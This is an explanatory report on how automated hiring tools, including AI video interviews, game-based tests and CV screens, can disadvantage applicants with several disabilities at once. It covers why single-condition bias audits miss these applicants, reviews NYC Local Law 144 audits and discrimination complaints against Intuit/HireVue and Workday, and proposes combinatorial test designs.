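Recorded interviews usually give applicants little time to prepare and a strict time limit for each answer. *Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that use data about earlier successful candidates to rate qualities such as engagement from facial expressions, eye contact, pitch and choice of words. An autistic applicant may avoid looking at the camera, and a blind applicant may not know exactly where it is, but neither has much to do with how well they would do most jobs.

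Other interview software relies mainly on the applicant's words. The *Complaint of Discrimination* that civil-rights lawyers filed in 2025 against the software company Intuit and the interview vendor HireVue describes three steps: speech recognition turns the spoken answer into text, a language model interprets the text, and another program scores the result against the skills the job requires. A stammer or a deaf accent can cause errors in the first step, so the other two programs interpret and score the wrong text. The lawyers cite a study in which several speech-recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

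*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a vendor that had job applicants play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. An applicant's score reflected how closely her play resembled the employees'. A hand tremor that slowed her clicks could greatly lower her score for one job and not affect it for another, depending on how much weight each model gave to speed.

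Games may still be fairer than interviews for some people. Willis, Powell-Rudy and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Use of Game-Based Assessments for Hiring Autistic Job Seekers*, suggest that games could suit autistic applicants because they put little emphasis on social communication. (Willis worked for HireVue, which sells game-based tests.) But replacing an interview with a game may create a new disadvantage for an autistic applicant who also has a hand tremor.

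Timed reasoning tests count correct answers within a limit, so anything that slows reading or typing can lower the score. Personality questionnaires record how far applicants agree with statements about themselves. Someone with an anxiety disorder may honestly disagree that she stays calm under pressure, and extra time will not change her answer. According to *Psychometric tests* (University of Cambridge Careers Service, 2024), a guide for disabled and neurodivergent applicants, employers typically set such tests at the start of recruitment. A low score can therefore end an application before anyone considers the rest of it.

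"Emotion recognition" can refer to software that tries to infer an applicant's emotions from her face or voice, or to tests that ask applicants to name the emotions shown in pictures of faces. Just Security reports that the European Union has banned employers from using the software. In the tests, autism can make the expressions harder to interpret, and low vision can make them harder to see.

### When accommodations work against each other

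Vendors usually offer a list of accommodations, each for one difficulty. SHL, a large test vendor, offers screen-reader support, extra time, large print, and text scripts of spoken sections for people with hearing loss. Some of these combine well. For example, a deaf applicant with low vision could read a text script in large print.

Captions on a video are less flexible. If they are part of the picture, she may lose half of each line off the edge of the screen when she enlarges them. An auditor who tested captions and magnification on different people could approve both. Whether they work together depends on how the vendor built them, which an auditor can check by turning both on.

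Spoken instructions, the usual substitute for text on a screen, can also fail a blind applicant with an auditory processing disorder, which makes speech hard to understand even when hearing is normal. A braille display, which forms letters from small moving pins, might work well for her, but only if the test supplies its questions as text that the device can read.

Extra time is probably the most familiar accommodation, but it can be harmful. The Intuit assessment took the applicant in the complaint about three hours, which 50% extra time would extend to four and a half. Someone with dyslexia and chronic back pain would then have enough time to read the questions but would have to sit for another hour and a half. They may also need breaks, which a test with a running clock may not allow.

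Extra time does not help an applicant whose speech the software cannot recognise. If the software gets half of her words wrong, it will get 100 wrong in a 200-word answer and 150 wrong in the 300-word answer she could give with 50% more time.

A standard time allowance can also be enough for either of two conditions but too small for both together. For example, a test might give applicants 60 seconds per question. Most need 50: 20 to read the question, 20 to think and 10 to enter the answer. Dyslexia doubles the reading time, and a hand tremor triples the time needed to enter the answer. Either condition alone brings the total to 70 seconds, which fits within the 75 that a 25% allowance provides. An applicant with both needs 90 seconds, so she runs out of time on every question, even though neither condition makes the other's delay longer. Auditors who checked the allowance separately for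 dyslexia and for tremor would find it sufficient both times.

### An illustration: one application from start to finish

The table compares three invented applicants. The first is blind, has an auditory processing disorder, and is applying for an office job she could do well with a screen reader and a braille display. The other two each have only one of her conditions.

| Stage | Blind applicant | Applicant with an auditory processing disorder | Applicant with both | Would separate tests find the fault? |
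|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle to prove she is human | Uses the audio version | Uses the picture version | Can use neither | No |
| Timed reasoning test | Listens at high speed and finishes with 50% extra time | Reads the screen and finishes in the normal time | Has to slow down and repeat the speech, and runs out of time | No |
| Game with coloured shapes | Cannot play | Plays normally | Cannot play | Yes |
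| Recorded interview | Listens to the questions | Reads the captions | Mishears a question and answers a different one | No |

The first stage is a common obstacle. Guide Dogs' *Breaking Barriers* (2026), a study of online recruitment in Australia, lists such picture puzzles and missing screen-reader support among the usual barriers in application portals. About a third of participants in research by the American Foundation for the Blind reported difficulty with job applications and screening tests.

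An auditor who tested each condition separately would find the problem with the game, because a blind applicant cannot play it whether or not she has another condition. The employer might then replace the game and believe it had fixed the process, even though the other three faults would remain.

If she cannot get past the puzzle, she never submits an application, so the employer has no rejection to count and an outcome audit would not include her.

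The employer would find it hard to detect the interview fault even in its own records. The candidate's speech is clear, so the transcript is accurate, and the software correctly scores it as a poor answer to the question. To discover what went wrong, somebody would have to ask her what she thought the question was. Sending the questions as plain text to her braille display would solve the problem.

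### What applicants with several disabilities have reported

Kameswaran and colleagues interviewed 19 disabled Americans, individually or in groups, about AI-scored interviews. Ten had disabilities in more than one category, including seven of the nine participants who had taken such an interview. The study is therefore one of the few sources on people whom single-condition audits leave out, although the researchers did not set out to compare them with people who have one condition.

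One participant had a mobility disability, a chronic condition and a mental health condition. On some days they found eye contact painful, and on days with severe brain fog they relied on the interviewer to clarify questions. A recorded interview that scores eye contact and offers no clarification could disadvantage this person in both ways on one day and in neither a week later, so an auditor who tests an applicant only once could easily miss the problem.

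A participant with dyslexia and a mobility disability described an ordinary interview that had gone well. The employer sent the questions in advance and allowed breaks, with five minutes between questions. These changes could help people with many different conditions, including combinations the employer had never considered. They are also hard to fit into a format designed to give every applicant the same question without warning and the same few minutes to answer.

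Participants also disliked the interviews because they could not ask about sick leave, see how an interviewer reacted to a guide dog, or explain why they spoke or moved in an unusual way. Many wanted employers to assess job skills instead of personality. CDT, a digital-rights organisation, likewise found that disabled workers in its study of computerised hiring tests doubted whether the tests could measure skills.

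None of the participants who had taken an AI-scored interview had been successful, but nine people are too few to support any conclusion about success rates, and the researchers had no access to scores. The study is better evidence of the ways these interviews can go wrong than of how often they do. The researchers also showed participants a HireVue marketing video and explained how such scoring works before asking for some of their reactions, which may have made the responses more negative. None of the nine was blind, and nobody in the sample reported being deaf.

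### What results from 400,000 candidates leave open

In a much larger audit in 2023, Kassir and colleagues, who worked for pymetrics, studied candidates for 60 jobs. Before playing the games, candidates could choose a version adapted for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD, and about 6% did.

| Adapted version | Job models analysed | Average impact ratio | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
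| Colour blindness | 17 | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| Dyslexia | 18 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| ADHD | 44 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

On average, users of the adapted versions passed at least as often as candidates who used no accommodation. This counts against the idea that game-based tests inevitably penalise disabled people. But the researchers analysed the three versions separately and reported no result for anyone who used two.

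Their rule for small groups would have made such a result unlikely. Following their reading of EEOC regulations, they left out any group that made up less than 2% of the candidates for a job. Only about 6% of candidates used any accommodation, so about a third of those would have had to use two for that group to reach the minimum.

Poor results for this group could also go unnoticed in the averages. If 10% of the people who used the ADHD version also needed help with dyslexia and passed half as often as everybody else, the ratio for ADHD would fall from 1.00 to 0.95. The ratios varied so much between jobs that a drop of this size would not have stood out.

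Candidates with other needs, such as a way to play without a mouse, had to rely on the employer to offer a different assessment. The favourable ratios therefore show little about how they fared.

Averaging over many jobs can also hide problems. Bommasani and colleagues analysed about four million applications that pymetrics had scored. Black applicants passed 52.5% of the time and white applicants 58.3%, an impact ratio of 0.90. But when each position was examined separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers did not analyse disability, but an average could also hide adverse impact in some positions for applicants who play an adapted version of the games, because pymetrics scored the 1,746 positions with 555 different models.

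Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused their results when they applied to its other clients. Somebody who played without a workable combination of accommodations could therefore be assessed on that result by several employers for most of a year. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The data cannot show how many of them were disabled.

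### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

Two complaints by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describe how such failures might affect real applicants. Both contain allegations, not findings by a court or agency.

The ACLU and its partners, including Public Justice, filed the first complaint in March 2025 with Colorado's civil-rights agency and the EEOC (Public Justice, 2025). They filed it for D.K., a Deaf Native American woman who belongs to the Pawnee people. She had worked for Intuit during five tax seasons, earned a bonus in each, and was helping to lead a team of about 400 tax advisers. When she applied for promotion to seasonal manager in 2024, Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue interview.

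According to the *Complaint of Discrimination*, she asked for a human captioner. Intuit replied that the software had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to use her browser's automatic captions. In an account published by the ACLU of Florida, she described these as "full of errors". Intuit rejected her and later sent feedback advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

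If the allegations are correct, speech recognition garbled the interview questions before the applicant read them, and it may also have garbled her answers before another program scored them. The human captioner she requested would have solved only the first problem. An auditor who checked whether deaf applicants could follow the questions with good captions might have approved the interview without noticing the second problem.

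The lawyers support the second allegation with an earlier episode. Intuit had used software to measure how closely D.K. followed her script on customer calls, and she scored poorly although customers rated her highly. She and her manager concluded that the software was mishearing her. Intuit moved her from phone calls to written chats and did not correct the measure. The episode suggests that speech recognition was inaccurate for her voice, but it involved a different program and does not show how HireVue's software handled her interview.

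Both companies have denied the allegations. HireVue has said that Intuit did not use its AI scoring for this interview. If so, the argument about mistranscribed answers does not apply to her case, but the complaint about captions still does.

The lawyers also allege that D.K. probably received a lower score because she is both Indigenous and Deaf. They cite research showing that speech recognition makes more errors with Indigenous speakers of English, and separate research on deaf speakers. Neither body of research measures errors for people who belong to both groups. The errors might add up, or a deaf accent might cause so many that dialect makes little further difference. Testing this would require recordings from deaf Indigenous speakers, hearing Indigenous speakers and deaf non-Indigenous speakers.

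The claim also has to meet the requirements of several laws. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers her deafness, Title VII covers her race, and Colorado's anti-discrimination law covers both.

### The complaint about Emotify

On 6 October 2026 the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. The complaint centres on Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions (ACLU, 2026). The ACLU argues that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may exclude qualified autistic people. Its announcement contains no test results and no response from Criteria.

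Employers in the United States may not require a medical examination or ask about disability before making a conditional job offer. If Emotify is similar enough to a diagnostic test, using it before such an offer could be unlawful even if autistic applicants passed as often as everyone else.

An auditor could find out whether autistic people do badly on Emotify without using combined profiles. A second condition matters more when the employer tries to accommodate an applicant. Enlarging the faces might be enough for an applicant with low vision, but if she is also autistic, she may see every face clearly and still choose the wrong emotion. An employer that knew only about her eyesight could conclude that it had accommodated her and that her low score was a fair measure of her ability.

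### Why a good group average does not settle an individual's case

An impact ratio compares groups, but the Americans with Disabilities Act also protects individuals. It prohibits tests and other selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" an individual with a disability or a class of disabled people. An employer can defend such a test by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no reasonable accommodation would enable the person to meet the standard.

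The Act also requires employers to choose and administer tests so that the results reflect the skills they are meant to measure. A reasoning test should not measure how well someone sees, speaks or uses their hands. A test may measure one of those abilities if the employer needs to assess it.

The invented applicant who misheard her interview question could have been screened out because of her disabilities even if blind applicants as a group passed the interview exactly as often as sighted ones. Equal pass rates would be useful evidence that the interview works for most blind people, but they would not settle her claim. A low pass rate for blind applicants also would not prove that the interview had wrongly excluded any particular applicant, since that person might have lacked the qualifications for the job.

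Aaron Konopasky, a senior attorney-advisor at the EEOC, told Just Security that two people with the same diagnosis can "present diagnoses very differently from each other". Test developers therefore have no single neurodivergent group to check their results on. Checking is even harder when people have several conditions, because each can vary in severity and change how the others affect a test.

Employers may have a good reason for a demanding test. Intuit told applicants that it timed the questions to reflect the time pressure of the role, which could be a legitimate aim, since tax customers expect prompt answers. But D.K.'s lawyers say Intuit already measured how quickly she responded to colleagues' problems and that she scored very well. If so, the company had more direct evidence of her speed at work than a timed video could provide.

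The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against liability for unequal effects concerned Title VII. It does not settle how courts should apply the rule against screening out disabled people, because that rule is in the text of a different statute.

The greater obstacle for an applicant may be getting evidence about her own assessment. D.K. asked Intuit for her personnel file in October 2024. Her lawyers say the company had provided only minimal documents by the time they filed the complaint. A full record could show whether software scored her answers and, if so, how it transcribed them.

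## What published audits of hiring tools report and omit

Much of the public evidence about AI hiring tools comes from New York City, where employers have had to publish a yearly bias audit of certain tools since July 2023. These audits break results down by sex and race. The city does not require figures on disability, and auditors rarely include them.

### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited by an independent auditor, who normally works from records of real applicants. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the city's consumer department, explains the calculations. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. The auditor does this separately for men and women, for seven racial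 and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two.

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the selection to the employer. Auditors of these tools find the median score of all applicants and calculate the share of each group that scored above it. This method can miss a disparity among higher scores. Suppose half of disabled applicants and half of non-disabled applicants score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, and 3% of disabled applicants reach it compared with 11% of the others, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.27.

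The categories come from a form on which employers report the sex and race of their workforce to the EEOC. The form doesn't cover disability or age, but the rule sets only a minimum, so auditors can add both. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. They also studied the public comments on the draft rules. According to Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, that analysis showed that industry lobbying helped keep the law's focus off disability, pregnancy and age.

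The city accepts that a combination of characteristics can need its own figures. In one of the department's invented examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but 0.33 for Asian women. The example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom score above the median, so a real result like this would be unreliable. It would still give the employer a reason to look further. The required tables have no row for disabled women or for people with two conditions.

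The law addresses disability separately, through a notice requirement. Employers must tell applicants in advance that they will use the tool, and explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation if other laws provide for one. The rule does not require employers to offer an alternative.

The law also excludes some software that affects disabled applicants. A program that only transcribes a video or audio interview does not count as a decision tool. The law may cover a second program that scores the transcript, but an auditor would see transcription errors only through their effect on the scores of each sex and race. Deaf applicants whose words the software garbled would be spread across those groups.

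### The two per cent exclusion

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the department's example of a CV screen, 17 of the 2,571 invented applicants, or 0.7%, are Native American women. The tool selects seven of them, which gives an impact ratio of 0.789. The auditor could omit this ratio, although it is the only one of the 14 combined ratios below four-fifths.

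The exclusion is sound because a single selection can noticeably change a small group's ratio. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have risen to 0.90. An auditor who uses the exclusion must justify it and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that the exclusion can remove the groups the law is meant to protect. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that the exclusion is in the department's rule, not the statute. The department could therefore narrow it without a new law.

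If the city added disability to the audit and kept the exclusion, people with several conditions could easily fall below the 2% threshold. Under the low estimate that 22% of disabled applicants have several conditions, disabled people would have to make up at least 9% of all applicants for this group to reach it. Under the high estimate of 48%, they would have to make up just over 4%.

Specific combinations of disabilities would be rarer still. If one applicant in ten were disabled, people with both a mental health condition and a back or limb problem, a common combination in Britain, would still make up only 1.6% to 2.0% of all applicants. Splitting that group by sex would put at least one of the two resulting groups well below the threshold.

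### How many employers publish an audit

Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

Those figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, which applies only if an employer relies entirely on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, and two companies with the same software can reach different answers. Some employers may not use such a tool, may send the notice by email, or may have put the audit somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers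 who comply but cannot tell how many of the rest should have.

Employers can also have a motive not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published disparity could support a much more expensive discrimination claim. Published audits may therefore show smaller disparities than unpublished ones. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they collected, 96% were above 0.8.

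A later search by Gerchick and colleagues found more audits, but still only 116 by early November 2024, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry survey suggests that nearly all of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automated screening.

The New York State Comptroller then reviewed how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the December 2025 report. City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline with questions about AI hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

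The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints, staff training and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to expect stronger enforcement, though DCI conducts these audits and benefits when more employers need them. Better enforcement should increase the number of published audits but would not add disability to them, because an audit can already comply without covering disability.

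### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues extracted the results of all 116 audits into a single dataset, which took six people hundreds of hours. The table shows what a reader could and could not learn from the audits.

| Information | What the audits contained |
|---|---|
| Groups | Nearly every audit reported only the required sex and race categories |
| Applicants of unknown sex or race | 83% of audits had some |
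| Groups under 2% | Ratios often missing for Pacific Islanders and Native Americans |
| Job or type of position | Not identifiable in 62% of audits |
| Date the employer first used the tool | Not identifiable in 86% of audits, though the law requires it |
| Source of data | Real applicants in 75% of reports, test data in 16%, unclear in 9% |

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios were for racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not sex alone. This is consistent with the earlier finding that most individual ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios.

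Missing data could change many of the results. To find out by how much, Gerchick and colleagues asked what would happen if every applicant of unknown background belonged to the same group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *k* passed, and *x* applicants are unknown, its true selection rate must lie between

*k* / (*n* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

At both limits, all the unknown applicants belong to the group, but they all fail at the lower limit and all pass at the upper limit.

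In the department's invented CV screen, 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. Seven of the 17 known Native American women passed. If all 250 unknown applicants were also Native American women, the group's selection rate could be from 7 in 267 (3%) to 257 in 267 (96%), depending on how many of the 250 passed. Dividing these rates by the rate for white men gives an impact ratio between 0.05 and 1.84. The published ratio of 0.789 is therefore very weak evidence about a group this small when the sex or race of so many applicants is unknown.

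By this calculation, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the real audits that disclosed how much data was missing. The researchers acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. If an auditor had never asked about disability, every applicant's status would be unknown, and the range would run from zero to 100%.

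Some of the test data was misleading. One audit used a random-number function to generate scores for its invented applicants, and in another the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Neither audit could show how the tool treats applicants. Invented applicants are a reasonable way to include rare combinations of conditions, but the tool itself has to score them. The rule lets an employer rely on test data only when there are too few real results for a statistically significant audit, so an auditor with enough real records would have to add disability tests voluntarily.

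An employer's posted audit may not show that employer's own results, because the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers who use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found many identical figures in the reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, and thought the figures likely came from the same analysis. This may be lawful, but it means that an applicant to JetBlue cannot tell from the report how the tool works with JetBlue's jobs, applicants and cut-off scores.

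### Why disability data are scarce

Employers hold data on sex and race partly because the federal government makes many of them report it. The closest equivalent for disability was the now-retired yes-or-no form for federal contractors. Old records from that form could help an auditor compare disabled and non-disabled applicants, but they could not be used to compare people who have one condition with people who have several.

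Answering the disability question was voluntary, and applicants have reasons to refuse. They may not trust that their answer will be hidden from the recruiter, or may not think of their depression or diabetes as a disability. The main difficulty for an auditor is that people who disclose may differ from people who don't.

Suppose a system passes 450 of 900 non-disabled applicants and 30 of 100 disabled ones, a true impact ratio of 0.60. Half of the disabled applicants disclose their disability. Most of these get the accommodation they need, and 20 of the 50 pass. The employer's records count the other 50 as non-disabled, and only 10 of them pass. The measured selection rates are then 40% for applicants recorded as disabled and 48% for those recorded as non-disabled, a ratio of 0.83. The system would appear to meet the four-fifths rule because the records leave the disabled applicants with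 the lowest pass rate out of the disabled group.

If the same share of both halves had passed, the measured ratio would have been 0.61, very close to the truth. Low disclosure therefore distorts the ratio much less when it is unrelated to whether people pass. People with several conditions may be especially hard to classify. Some have to disclose because they need an accommodation, while others may mention only the condition they expect an employer to accept.

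A form that listed 36 conditions could record combinations of disabilities, but it would give employers sensitive medical information. A published row for deaf-blind applicants to a small company might also identify one person. An independent auditor could hold the answers and publish only pooled results, but applicants would have to trust that arrangement.

Audits that include disability have mostly avoided asking people to self-identify. Kassir and colleagues studied three conditions without asking a medical question, relying instead on candidates' choice of adapted games. Researchers such as Glazko and colleagues invented their applicants, so they needed no personal data.

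*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* proposes nine items that every audit should disclose, including results for combined groups, and argues that none requires demographic data an institution does not already hold. This makes the proposal easy to adopt for sex and race, but most employers lack the disability data needed to calculate combined results that include disability.

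### How an average over many jobs hides disparities

Even with good data, an auditor can hide a disparity by pooling applications for different jobs. Bommasani and colleagues tested this on the applications scored by pymetrics. Their study concerns race, not disability, but it is the best evidence on how pooling affects the audit of a real hiring tool.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, gives the example of a tool that looks fair on average but recommends Black applicants often for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs.

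The researchers therefore tested each position separately for adverse impact, counting only gaps that were unlikely to arise by chance. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 showed adverse impact. Hundreds of tests will produce some false positives, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results to 5%. About 82 positions remained, which is the 10.6% reported earlier.

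Grouping similar jobs did not solve the problem. The table shows the results for Black applicants in three occupational groups.

| Occupational group | Impact ratio for the whole group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 5 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 8 |
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 2 |

All three groups pass the four-fifths rule overall, but each contains positions that fail it. Asian applicants faced adverse impact in 5.3% of positions. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions as often as it did applicants from the most favoured group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

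These figures are probably too low because about 60% of applicants had no race on record, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 people had reported their race. However, most applicants with a known country were outside the United States, so the results don't measure how often American employers would have faced a legal claim.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position. They note that this may conflict with New York's guidance, which gives an example of an audit that pools a vendor's records from several employers.

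Separate results by position are desirable for people with several conditions, but hard to get. Each position in the pymetrics data drew about 2,400 applications on average. If 6% of applicants chose an adapted version of the games, as in the study by Kassir and colleagues, that would be 144 people per position. If a tenth of those needed two adaptations, an auditor would have only 14 people for judging how that position's model treated this group. Pooling positions gives the auditor enough people for an estimate, but can hide poor results in particular jobs.

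### What other laws ask

The federal government has offered employers less help on this subject since January 2025, when the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website after a change of administration. The removed documents included a 2022 guide to AI and the Americans with Disabilities Act, in which the EEOC warned employers that a vendor's claim to have tested a tool for racial or sex bias did not show that the tool was fair to disabled people, because disabilities differ so much from one another.

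In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing liability for unequal effects, and that September the EEOC moved to close pending complaints based only on such effects. The Justice Department's opinion and the end of the contractor form followed in 2026. The Americans with Disabilities Act has not changed, and applicants can still sue under its rule against tests that screen out disabled people. But employers have lost the federal explanation of how the Act applies to AI, and private lawsuits and state laws have become more important.

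California's Civil Rights Council brought in rules on automated hiring tools in October 2025. Under these rules, a tool that measures reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against disabled people, and an employer may have to provide an accommodation. A puzzle or game that is likely to reveal a disability counts as a medical inquiry. Employers do not have to test their tools for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer did so, how thorough the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. An employer that tested only for bias against people with single conditions, and not combinations of them, might therefore have to defend that choice.

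Since January 2025, California's employment law has also covered discrimination based on a combination of protected characteristics. A disabled Black woman could therefore argue that an employer discriminated against her because of her combination of disability, race and sex. Because the law lists physical and mental disability separately, someone with depression and a bad back could make a similar argument. Two physical conditions would be harder to fit into that wording, although the law still protects a person who has both.

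According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 and require employers to give notice when they use AI in these decisions. The Act protects disabled people, but the amendments do not require an audit.

Colorado's 2024 AI law went further. It defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful unequal effects on disabled people, and it placed duties on both the companies that develop high-risk systems and those that use them. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes a duty to document impact assessments and to notify the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination. The paper, written in April 2026, gave June 2026 as the law's starting date.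 The legislature had already postponed it from February, under continuing pressure to rewrite the law.

The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk. Providers must use suitably representative data, look for biases that could lead to discrimination and make their systems accessible to disabled people. The Act also lets them process sensitive data, such as health information, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could ease the shortage of disability data for providers who can persuade people to supply it. Bommasani and colleagues say these duties begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

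| Law | Starting date | Disability | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Not in the audit; notice must explain how to request an accommodation | Figures for sex combined with race |
| California | October 2025 for the AI rules | Discrimination banned; games and timed tests may need accommodations | Protected by law; no figures required |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Discriminatory use of AI banned | No specific duty |
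| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | June 2026 after one postponement | Unequal effects covered; impact assessments | No specific duty |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 on the original timetable | Bias checks and accessibility | No specific duty |

None of these laws requires an employer to publish selection rates for disabled applicants. New York requires the most detailed figures but leaves out disability, and the laws that cover disability let employers and vendors decide how to measure it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut instead has a law, in effect since October 2026, that stops employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

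Sharma and Molamohammadi also criticize rules that treat a hiring tool as one product with one owner. An employer may combine one company's CV reader with another's ranking model and its own cut-off score, and the combination can be unfair even if each part passes its own test. New York puts all the audit duties on the employer, who often can't inspect the software, and vendors can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. The paper relies on legal analysis and an invented example, so it shows how such failures could happen but not how common they are.

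### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its hiring algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). His complaint describes two conditions, anxiety and depression. An audit that tests one condition at a time would therefore have no profile like his, and the tables New York requires would count him only as a Black man.

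In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join his age claim against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge ruled that claims under California law could go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two documents that Workday filed on 10 November 2026. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which it says would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. In the other, it asks the judge to break up the age group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored the group's members.

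Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that the three disputed features came from two companies, were trained on different data and work differently for each customer, and that customers can switch them on or off. Two of the features compare an application or CV with a job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

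If Workday is right about those differences, the case for treating all the applicants as one group is weaker, and an overall impact ratio is less informative, as in the pymetrics data. The court has not decided whether any of the features discriminated against anyone.

The decision on group claims could matter a great deal to people with several conditions. Applicants suing as a group can pay for experts and obtain records that none of them could afford alone. Those records may still contain little about disability, since many applicants never disclosed one. An applicant suing alone could also face the problem of small numbers that defeated the plaintiff in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*. The judge is due on 9 March 2027 to hear Workday's request to break up the group bringing age claims, according to Mills.

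## How to build a richer set of test cases

An audit of ten conditions needs ten profiles to test each condition alone. Adding the 45 possible pairs and 120 possible sets of three brings the total to 175. Covering men and women from four racial groups raises it to 175 × 2 × 4 = 1,400 profiles. The auditor can build each profile on 50 different base CVs so that the result doesn't depend on one person's career. Comparing each of these CVs with a version that mentions no disability then takes 70,000 comparisons.

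Limiting each test case to three conditions leaves out fairly few people. KFF found that 91% of disabled working-age Americans had three or fewer types of difficulty in 2024. Drawing those conditions from a list of only ten probably leaves out more people.

### Why the cost depends on the assessment

An experiment with 70,000 comparisons is an ordinary size for a language model that reads CVs. Wang and colleagues ran about that many on each of their 29 models. If each comparison took 2,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and a million tokens cost $5, the full set would cost $700.

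Interviews and timed games are harder to test because a real person has to take them. Ten volunteers for each of the 1,400 profiles would mean 14,000 people, and some combinations are so rare that an auditor might not find ten. She also can't add or remove a person's disability between sittings, so she has to compare volunteers who differ in much more than their disabilities. She therefore has to pick a few combinations and look for barriers rather than estimate pass rates. Recordings can help a little, since she can play one deaf speaker's answers to several speech-recognition systems.

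Even for CVs, the full list soon becomes too long. With Ne'eman's 36 diagnostic categories instead of ten conditions, the same design would need about 3.1 million comparisons. Varying severity or employment gaps would multiply that number again, so auditors need a way to choose which cases to test.

### Covering arrays

Software testers have the same problem, since a program with dozens of settings has more combinations than anyone can test. Between 1999 and 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied what triggered known software failures. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, most failures involved one or two factors, progressively fewer involved three or more, and almost none involved more than six. Testing every combination of four to six factors can therefore come close to testing everything.

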